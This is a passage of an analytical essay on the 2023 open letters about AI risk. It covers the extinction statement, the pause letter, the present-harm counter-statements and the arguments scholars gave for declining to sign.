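- Regulators should examine such systems throughout their development, including the choice of training data. This was also AI Now's idea.
- A human should be able to step in and override a high-risk system, as the EU's draft AI law required.

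The Center argued that each would serve both groups of researchers. Scrutiny of training data, for example, could reduce algorithmic bias and help prevent a system from learning the wrong goal. The one-page document offered present-harm researchers more than the statement did. But journalists wrote about the statement, because 350 famous people had signed it and none had signed the document.

The Center could have left out policy and still mentioned present harm. A few words about misinformation or bias would probably not have driven away the company heads, because agreeing that such things are bad costs them nothing. There was a reason to leave the words out all the same. The Center wanted to show how many people took the most severe risks seriously, and anyone who signed a longer list could later say that they had been thinking of misinformation. (The organisers of the 2025 Global Call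 for AI Red Lines made the opposite choice and left out "extinction".)

### The signer who thinks extinction unlikely

A scholar might put the chance of extinction from AI this century at one in a thousand and think that research and regulation could reduce it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all eight billion people alive equals, on average, eight million deaths, and governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller losses. This scholar can honestly sign the statement, since every phrase is compatible with the estimate. A colleague with the same estimate might refuse to sign because they accept the distraction argument.

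Readers could not have known from the signatures that Hinton's estimate is 100 to 200 times higher than this scholar's, and the headlines would suggest the higher figure. The New York Times wrote that AI "Poses 'Risk of Extinction'", and the BBC reported that experts said AI could lead to extinction.

Two days after the launch, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed the statement and that the press coverage had surprised him. He did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons and called for as much effort as the world spends on future pandemics, which he considered "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

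Schneier's mistake is hard to excuse from the text alone, because "extinction" is the statement's fifth word. Yet he was a careful reader with decades of experience in public debate about risk, and he took the comparison for the main point. He also quoted Lazar and colleagues' article and agreed that more urgent harms deserved more weight. Anybody counting names would have put them on opposite sides, because he had signed the statement and they had published a rebuttal of it.

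His case weakens the strongest argument for brevity. The Center avoided listing dangers partly so that a signature would have a definite meaning, but he still read the statement in a way that made extinction hardly matter. One retraction among more than 350 signers does not show that such misreadings were common. Most of the prominent signers had talked about extinction elsewhere, and those remarks show their views more clearly than their signatures do.

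### The statement in 2026

In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety still displayed the sentence unchanged, with a form for new signatures and no policy attached. The preamble was almost the same as the version DW quoted in 2023, but the Center had added "advanced" before "AI" where it mentions the risks that people find difficult to voice.

The Center sorts the names into two groups, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who co-wrote the study of the two fields' research papers, is in the first. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, is in the second, together with Altman and McKibben. Many of the job titles are out of date. The page still describes Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and Mira Murati as its chief technology officer, though both left the company in 2024. The list is therefore a poor guide to who would sign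 now.

Krueger, who says he initiated the sentence, has since gone much further. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, January 2026) repeats the sentence's opening words but replaces "a global priority" with an "overriding" one. He thought extinction or the complete disempowerment of humanity could be more likely than not, and he called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

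## Present harm: the counter-statements of 2023

Present-harm researchers answered the pause letter within days. By early November 2023, they had been joined by trade unions, civil-rights groups and workers who label data for AI companies in publishing critical texts. Some were direct replies to the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety. Others were addressed to a government that the writers believed was listening mainly to technology companies. All the texts gave priority to harm that AI already does, although the writers differed on what that harm included.

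### Where present harm stops

The four researchers who replied to the pause letter on 31 March wrote, in DAIR's summary of their statement, that AI's harms "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". By this standard, the harm must already be happening and some person or company must be responsible for it.

Taken literally, the first condition excludes every harm from an unreleased model, but present-harm researchers rarely applied it so strictly. "Stochastic Parrots" itself made predictions in 2021. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, it called for research on the effects of software that mimics humans "in order to block foreseeable harm". According to DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*, many of the harms in that paper have since occurred, including the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content. *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), which a group of international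 experts wrote in April to influence the EU's AI law, warns against "overfitting to the concerns of the day" and calls ChatGPT and its rivals "just the tip of the iceberg".

So a foreseeable harm from the next model can count as a present harm, at least if it resembles one people have already suffered. Suppose an employer replaces its applicant-screening software with next year's model. Nobody has yet lost a job offer because of the new model, but earlier hiring systems penalised applicants with Black-sounding names, and a researcher can test whether this one does the same. If it does, the employer and the developer are responsible.

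It is less clear what to do with a model that could help a small group design a deadly virus. People would be responsible, but there is no earlier case to learn from. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, US Vice President Harris (2023) put AI-designed bioweapons among the "existential threats" and treated harms that AI was already causing as a separate group.

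The definition does not cover a model that escapes its developers' control. The four authors also rejected the usual way of describing such a system. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they wrote that this language "misattributes agency", because accountability lies with the builders and not with what they build. That is a sound rule for assigning blame, but it does not settle whether a system could escape control, since a company would be just as accountable for that as for a system that discriminated.

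The two kinds of harm can also overlap. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could add to existential risk by affecting decisions about climate change and nuclear war. FLI cited the paper in the pause letter. She objected, telling Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

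### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell were the only signatories of the 31 March statement. (Mitchell appears on the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".) They addressed no particular government but wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

PC Gamer reproduced their list of the main dangers: companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a few firms; synthetic media spread, reproducing oppression and making it harder to know what is true; and power becomes concentrated in a few people, which worsens social inequality.

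The four also objected to FLI's call for institutions to cope with the disruption that AI "will cause". They said that people had no duty to adjust to whatever "a few privileged individuals" decided to build, and that the race to build larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". FLI could fairly have replied that calling for a pause also meant refusing to treat the race as inevitable. But in its letter FLI did take the arrival of the technology for granted, and mostly discussed how fast it should come and with what precautions.

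FLI responded the same day in its FAQ, where it acknowledged present harms and thanked the scholars who had exposed them. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted the passage thanking the scholars. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously. He defended the citation on narrower grounds: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence."

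This defence doesn't work for the paper, because its authors disputed the sentence that Tegmark said they endorsed. That sentence was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", which they considered imaginary. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter.

Other present-harm researchers soon supported the statement. On 3 April the research institute Data & Society recommended it in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) and called for rights-based government regulation instead of more self-regulation by companies. When the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement at the end of May, DAIR reissued the March text, as Popular Science reported in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. It could do so because the text mainly criticized the attention given to imagined machines. That criticism had little to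 do with the pause and applied to the extinction statement as well as the pause letter.

### Who gets to warn the public

On 8 May, sixteen women and non-binary experts published a letter to news media and policymakers. They described themselves as "of the global majority", a term for the non-white peoples who make up most of the world's population. The signatories included Gebru, the internet scholar Safiya Noble, Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, Rosemary Ajayi of the Digital Africa Research Lab and Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar Internet Project.

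According to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), two recent events had annoyed the sixteen experts. Journalists had written admiring profiles of Geoffrey Hinton after he warned about existential danger, and the White House had invited the heads of large AI companies to discuss responsible development. The experts saw a long history of people ignoring alarms from anyone who was not "a masculine tech executive". They had themselves experienced discrimination by AI systems, harassment campaigns and government surveillance.

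Coding Rights' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* invited journalists and officials to cover a wider range of problems and consult a wider range of experts. A newspaper could have done this the next day without waiting for a law. But three weeks later, press coverage of the extinction statement still led with Hinton and the heads of AI companies.

### The FAccT statement of June

The *Statement on AI Harms and Policy* is about 130 words long. Its first signatories were five members of FAccT's executive committee: Carlos Castillo, Alexandra Chouldechova, Maria De-Arteaga, Michael Ekstrand and Seth Lazar. Lazar had just co-written a rebuttal of the extinction statement. The signatories asked policymakers for "sound policy" based on existing research, and for full use of the tools researchers had already developed to design, audit or resist AI systems.

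VentureBeat counted more than 150 other signatories at the launch, including two former White House advisers, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. FAccT now gives the number as "250+", though at least two people appear twice on the list. The list includes prominent critics of the technology industry such as Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. It also includes several people known for their work on catastrophic risk, among them Andrew Critch, Roman Yampolskiy, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and David Krueger, who says he initiated the extinction statement.

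They could all sign because the committee had written nothing against them. It mentioned neither extinction nor a pause, and it "welcomed" the growing calls to protect the public. It also claimed that FAccT's research had "long anticipated" harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which both catastrophic-risk researchers and scholars of credit scoring could accept. As with the extinction statement, brevity helped win wide support, because the committee said that policy should follow research without specifying which research or which policy.

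Governments could also easily ignore the statement. The committee named no bill, agency or deadline, so no official had to accept or refuse anything.

### The BCS letter

In July BCS, the British computing society, published an open letter with more than 1,300 signatories that also rejected talk of doom, but on the grounds that AI was a force for good. The signatories wanted Britain to lead in setting professional standards for the people who build AI.

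DAIR and BCS both dismissed the threat of extinction in their 2023 letters, but their positions were less alike than that suggests. Gebru and her co-authors, in the DAIR letter, rejected "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and thought both fantasies helped companies sell their products, whereas BCS dismissed only the apocalypse. A letter defending AI's reputation offers little to a warehouse worker whose employer tracks every movement, although professional standards might help if they restrained the people who design the tracking software.

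### Civil-rights groups and workers in the United States

The American civil-rights groups' text had an advantage over the others because President Biden was about to sign an executive order on AI, and the groups could tell him what to put in it. They could also cite the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, which set out five nonbinding principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

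In early August 2023, nine organisations, including the NAACP, the Center for American Progress and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, wrote to Biden and Vice President Harris. They asked for protection from AI's "current and potential harms", which covers more than present harm (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*). Their central demand was that no federal agency should use an AI system until it was shown to be "effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory" (quoted in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public*, 2023). This put the burden of proof on the agency, much as FLI's demand for systems that were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" had put it on developers. The civil-rights groups set an easier test, since an agency can check a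 benefits algorithm for discrimination before using it.

A month later, a larger coalition asked for the same thing. Its letter of 5 September, on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023), called on the administration to make the Blueprint binding on the federal government's own use of AI. More than 60 organisations backed it, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023).

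Senator Ed Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and other members of Congress repeated the coalition's demand in their own letter to Biden, which the Office of Senator Ed Markey presented as an echo of the coalition's. Biden signed the order at the end of October, and The Conversation's *Biden’s executive order puts civil rights in the middle* treated it as a sign that civil rights had become central to AI regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a July 2026 letter to a commission of House Democrats, published by the consumer-law organisation NCLC (2026), civil-rights groups were still asking for mandatory bias testing.

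In October 2023, 24 organisations, some representing workers, sent a separate letter to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, as he opened the second of his closed meetings on AI. Turkopticon, which represents people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, gave the guest list as 12 industry executives, five academics, three members of civil society and one labour leader. The other signatories included DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and a union of Google workers.

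Turkopticon's *AI Worker Letter to Schumer* gives the most detailed account of present harm of any of these texts. Amazon's package scanners time workers to the second, with quotas as high as one item every 11 seconds. Some Mechanical Turk workers earn less than the federal minimum wage, and up to a third of their working time is unpaid. Delivery workers in New York call the app that manages them "jefe fantasma", or ghost boss.

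The organisations made eight demands. They wanted Congress to protect the pay and safety of data workers, restrict surveillance and automated management, deal with opaque systems for hiring and firing, and stop rewarding companies for replacing or deskilling their staff. They also wanted stronger rights to organise. Their model was the contract that Hollywood's writers had just won, under which writers keep their credit and pay even when a studio uses AI. Most of the demands would change the bargaining power of people who work with AI, and few concern its design. A developer could therefore meet every technical standard in the pause letter and leave these workers no better off.

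### The letter to Rishi Sunak

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and companies to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the campaign group Connected by Data and the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group published an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity".

The organisers claimed more than 100 signatories. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) describes them as civil society organisations but also lists academics and experts, so the total probably mixes groups and individuals. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed, as did several people associated with BCS. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also noted the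 American union federation AFL-CIO and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers. That figure shows the signatories' political weight, not how many workers had an opinion about the summit.

The signatories complained that the government had shut out the people most affected by AI and was "overly focused" on remote existential risks. The full text, published by the TUC, gives examples similar to those in the other counter-statements: algorithms that dismiss workers, unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and large companies squeezing out artists and small businesses. The signatories wanted affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table", both at the summit and afterwards, but did not ask for a particular law. They also claimed that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing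 future risks", which presents the two tasks as stages of the same work.

By then it was too late to change the guest list. Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, had already announced a limit of 100 guests and blamed the small venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The agenda had changed somewhat before the letter. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the government first planned to discuss existential risk and biosecurity, then added subjects such as misinformation after feedback over the summer. Private lobbying in July may therefore have achieved more than the public letter in October.

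Sunak had defended his priorities in a speech four days before the letter appeared. He said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. He also refused to rush regulation, asking how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That question was reasonable for future models, but it was a poor excuse for inaction on predictive policing, which researchers had been studying for years.

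Some of the few civil-society guests at Bletchley Park made this point in a joint statement. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, twelve organisations and individuals wrote that there was already "a decade's worth of evidence" of harm, and that needing more research in some areas was no reason to delay action in others. Nelson and Raji signed, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The twelve wanted governments to enforce existing law first, then require independent testing, establish legal liability and give regulators the power to punish companies. They conceded that they could not represent everyone the organisers had left out.

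Harris gave the most sympathetic official reply, in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that threats to humanity's existence demanded action, then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The letter to Sunak may not have influenced her, since the American civil-rights groups had already written to her twice.

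### What the two sides agreed on

The counter-statements and the pause letter have a good deal of policy in common.

| Policy | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Counter-statements |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Help people tell real media from synthetic | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors agreed, and said they had proposed it in 2021 |
| Outside checks | Independent experts audit the safety protocols for advanced AI | The Bletchley guests wanted independent testing at every stage of development and use |
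| Liability | Make developers liable for harm | The Bletchley guests wanted liability, and redress for victims |
| Regulators | Create authorities dedicated to AI | The Bletchley guests wanted existing laws enforced first, then new powers |
| Economic disruption | Build institutions to help society cope | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors refused to "adapt"; the workers' groups wanted stronger labour rights |
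| Computing power | Track large stocks of it | No equivalent in the FAccT, Bletchley, TUC or workers' texts |

The agreement on watermarking is the clearest, because Gebru and her co-authors stated it before complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. The agreement on audits is looser. FLI wanted companies to help write the protocols that outsiders would check. The Bletchley guests did not want companies to "assign and mark their own homework", and wanted regulators and researchers to decide what access evaluators get.

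The proposals also differ in which systems auditors would examine. FLI's protocols were for advanced AI, so they would not cover a simple program that wrongly stops a family's benefits, which is a typical case for present-harm researchers. A law requiring independent tests of every AI system that makes important decisions about people would cover the benefits program but could miss a powerful model still inside a laboratory. The Bletchley guests' wording, testing "at all stages" of development and deployment, is broad enough to cover both.

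The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since moved towards the workers' position. In 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups led a letter, backed by 40 organisations, asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. FLI signed after the letter had gone to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

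## Why ethics scholars declined to sign

Many researchers who study AI's present harms agreed with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about watermarks and audits but publicly rejected its pause letter and the later extinction statement. Few have said whether an organiser invited them to sign, so most of their explanations are reactions to the finished texts.

Ethics scholars usually used interviews, opinion pieces and tweets to explain why they didn't sign. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any academic papers that made the case against AI existential risk systematically, so in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* they rebuilt three popular arguments as premises and conclusions and criticised them. Risto Uuk works for FLI, which is a reason to check their verdicts carefully. The critics had six main reasons for not signing.

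### Attention for people AI already hurts

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters in response to the pause letter that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained in June 2023 that people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problems regulation has to solve. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender pointed to wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance and deepfake pornography. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, worried about "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

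| Premise | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is hurting people now, and governments could do something about it. | Many signers agree, so this alone is no reason to refuse. |
| 2. The public, lawmakers and funders can give AI only so much attention and money. | The amount is limited but not fixed. Alarm about one danger of AI can make people notice the others. |
| 3. Warnings about extinction use up part of that attention and money. | Experiments on public opinion mostly contradict this. The evidence on money and laws is thin. |
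| 4. So anyone who cares about present victims should not sign. | This follows only if the loss outweighs whatever signing does to make extinction less likely. |

One worry is that warnings can have unintended side effects. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and three co-authors, explains that institutions have finite attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. If famous scientists all talk about extinction, journalists and officials may follow them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave the usual answer when he told Popular Science that ignoring present harms and prioritising them exclusively would both be "reckless", but this doesn't address the worry about unintended effects.

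Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as an existential danger. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

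These are the changes in ratings among people who read the existential headlines. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
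| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less, but the difference narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The drop disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement with a larger sample in Study 3. The Study 3 figures imply a 95% range for the effect of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm was more likely.

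The ratings are crude, however. Participants thought existential outcomes would have about as much impact as immediate ones, which is strange if they were picturing human extinction. They also rated each danger separately, so they could give both a high score, while a senator with time for one AI bill this year has to choose between them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following months of news coverage.

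The experiments can't show what happens to funding or legislation, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't study foundations or parliaments. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes much further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more accurately says that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

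The evidence on whether AI safety drew funding away from research on present harms is mixed. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. But Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism and probably would not have spent that money on present-harm research otherwise. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million and the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million. Both grants were larger than its earlier ones to the same organisations, but foundations plan grants months ahead, so these are weak evidence about funding in later years.

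Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians did not neglect present harms. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park is better evidence for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be "some" distraction, because a developer who removes biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

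Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also complicate the argument. They tested campaign messages and found that public concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, extinction does not compete strongly for the public's attention, though a minister may still listen to a Nobel laureate who warns of it.

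### Exaggerated claims about AI

When the extinction statement came out, Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a similar complaint about the pause letter, in more detail, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the inflated claims of a product's makers. FLI had cited OpenAI's own paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive".

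| Premise | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 1. The statements credit AI with abilities it does not have. | Some of these abilities have since arrived. |
| 2. People who read the warnings come to believe in these abilities. | Readers may also conclude that the product is unsafe. |
| 3. That belief helps the companies that sell AI. | It also strengthens the case for regulating them. |
| 4. So signing does the companies' marketing for them. | The effect depends on what the text asks for, and some texts ask for things companies oppose. |

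Hoes and Gilardi's results give the second premise some support. People who read about existential danger rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Much of the first premise is now out of date. Goudarzi wrote in 2023 that language models "aren't very good at innovating", which was reasonable at the time. By late 2026, general-purpose models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a model's exam results are weak evidence of its usefulness in real work. That is still a good reason to distrust exams, but models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors treated "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, but it now exists for a growing number of tasks.

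Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported Bender's claim that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'". This claim is harder to judge. If a mind requires awareness, nobody has shown that an AI system has one. But a system doesn't need awareness to be dangerous or to do a person's job. Bender (2026) still argues that flexible learning is an illusion, because separate, purpose-built systems handle protein folding, chess, translation and conversation. This is true of chess engines and the best-known protein-folding programs but wrong about large general models, since the same model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

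Other parts of the case have held up. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that people would rely on AI when they shouldn't, and cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 articles written with an automated tool. They also predicted that attackers would not need a leap in the models' abilities to exploit assistants connected to other software. Models still state falsehoods confidently, and users may be less inclined to check a more impressive model.

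### Do extinction warnings serve AI companies?

Critics have described three ways the warnings could make companies richer or more powerful. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to have one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor thought fear of misuse gave companies an excuse for secrecy, and noted that OpenAI had used it to justify withholding details of GPT-4. Lazar and colleagues suspected that the rules company heads proposed for future rogue AI would entrench those executives' power, and they distrusted people who wanted to profit from AI while also being the ones to protect humanity from it.

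Some critics went further and accused companies of doing this deliberately. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Narayanan, more cautiously, called the long-term concerns "valid" in a tweet quoted by Techdirt, but said that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms.

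Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment. They also point out that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did, and that frightening lawmakers is a risky way to avoid regulation. Most heads of the largest technology companies have been dismissive of the dangers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, said in February 2015, before the company existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he can't have invented the fear to sell ChatGPT.

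A sincere warning can still be good for business, and a company gives up nothing by issuing one that comes with no rule. The company heads who signed the extinction statement did not agree to any rule by signing. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he personally offered the 2025 superintelligence statement to the head of every leading American AI company, and none signed.

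Critics can cite this record as evidence that company heads support warnings only when doing so requires nothing of them. The record is equally consistent with Tegmark's belief that many people in AI safety consider superintelligence dangerous but inevitable, and would rather build it themselves than leave it to a rival. Either way, it weakens the claim that any warning about extinction helps the companies. They got good publicity from a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy, but they avoided a demand to stop building their main product.

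### The organisers, their money and their friends

The "Stochastic Parrots" authors first criticised FLI itself. In a passage that Axbom reposted, they called it "a longtermist organization" aligned with a future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create "trillions of digital people". They were "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a set of priorities and a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer.

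Put in steps, with the reply after each premise, the argument runs:

1. *The organisers hold a philosophy that values far-future people so highly that it crowds out the living.* Loi and colleagues explain why they think so: if you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future lives, no present injustice can compete. But a person can fear extinction without this calculation, simply for the sake of the people now alive.
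2. *Their donors and allies have a stake in AI.* This is true of Musk, but having a stake does not make a claim false. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and both are university professors who had worried publicly about these risks.
3. *A signature strengthens the organisers as well as the text.* This is the hardest premise to answer. FLI quoted its signatories in a policy brief within weeks, including one who had by then distanced himself from the demand.
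4. *So nobody should sign, whatever the text says.* That would rule out almost any coalition, but it is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the organisers do serious harm.

Signing a letter publicly allies the signer with its backers, so people sometimes refuse to sign even when they agree with what it says. That differs from dismissing the risk of extinction because Musk believes in it, which would be bad reasoning, since the origin of an argument doesn't affect whether it is true.

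In Popular Science's article on the pause letter, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that longtermists had promoted very capable AI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires believed them and companies set out to build it, and that only then did the longtermists panic at how fast it was progressing. Tegmark's complaint about colleagues who want to "race to superintelligence safely" partly supports this account.

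As an example of political influence, Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy, which placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators leading Chuck Schumer's forums on AI. The example shows that the programme had access, but not what the access achieved. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) say that one of the nine forums was devoted entirely to extinction, which they thought was more than the subject deserved. The other eight covered other subjects.

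### Blaming machines

The complaint about misattributed agency from Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors applies both to FLI's "nonhuman minds" and to the Center for AI Safety's extinction "from AI". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) extend the objection to everyday phrases. They argue that a chatbot does not make "mistakes" or answer questions, and that people who talk as if it did will overlook how different it is from a human mind.

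1. *The statements describe AI as an agent with purposes of its own.* They do, though "from AI" also covers people who misuse it, as Bengio's list of dangers showed.
2. *People who describe a product this way let its makers off the hook.* They may, but they don't have to. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite precisely because everyone knows that the dog can act by itself.
3. *So the signers help companies avoid accountability.* This depends on what else the text contains, and FLI wanted companies to be liable for harm.

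Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher, appeared on Bender and Hanna's podcast in May 2026 and discussed a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Tegmark, David Krueger and others. She said that speakers on such panels compare AI to nuclear weapons, but nobody thinks the bombs have agency, since people decide how many to build and whether to use them.

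But in a clip that the podcast played, Krueger said that companies were trying to build systems able to act "autonomously over long time frames without any human oversight". If they succeed, the analogy with a bomb no longer holds. Hanna accused Krueger of displacing accountability from the many people who decide to connect such systems to important infrastructure. Yet Krueger had just named the companies' goal as the source of the danger, and Bender admitted that he sounded as if he was holding the companies accountable.

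Swoboda and colleagues examine the related argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed and carelessness, so governments should tackle those failings and needn't spend much on AI takeover scenarios. They reply that researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still create a danger together. If that also counts as a human failing, then so does every technological disaster, and the advice to reduce human failings becomes empty. Somebody would still have to study how people might lose control of AI to know which failings matter.

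### The wrong remedy

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effects on work were among the main risks of AI, but they thought a pause would not help with any of them.

1. *Stopping new models does nothing for people whom existing models have harmed.* This is correct. FLI's other proposals, such as liability, might have helped them, but journalists paid these much less attention.
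2. *Containment cannot work, because language models are cheap to build and easy to copy.* This is half right. In 2023 a four-gigabyte model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook. The most advanced models still need enormous computing power, however, so governments could delay the next level of ability even if they could not suppress the last one.
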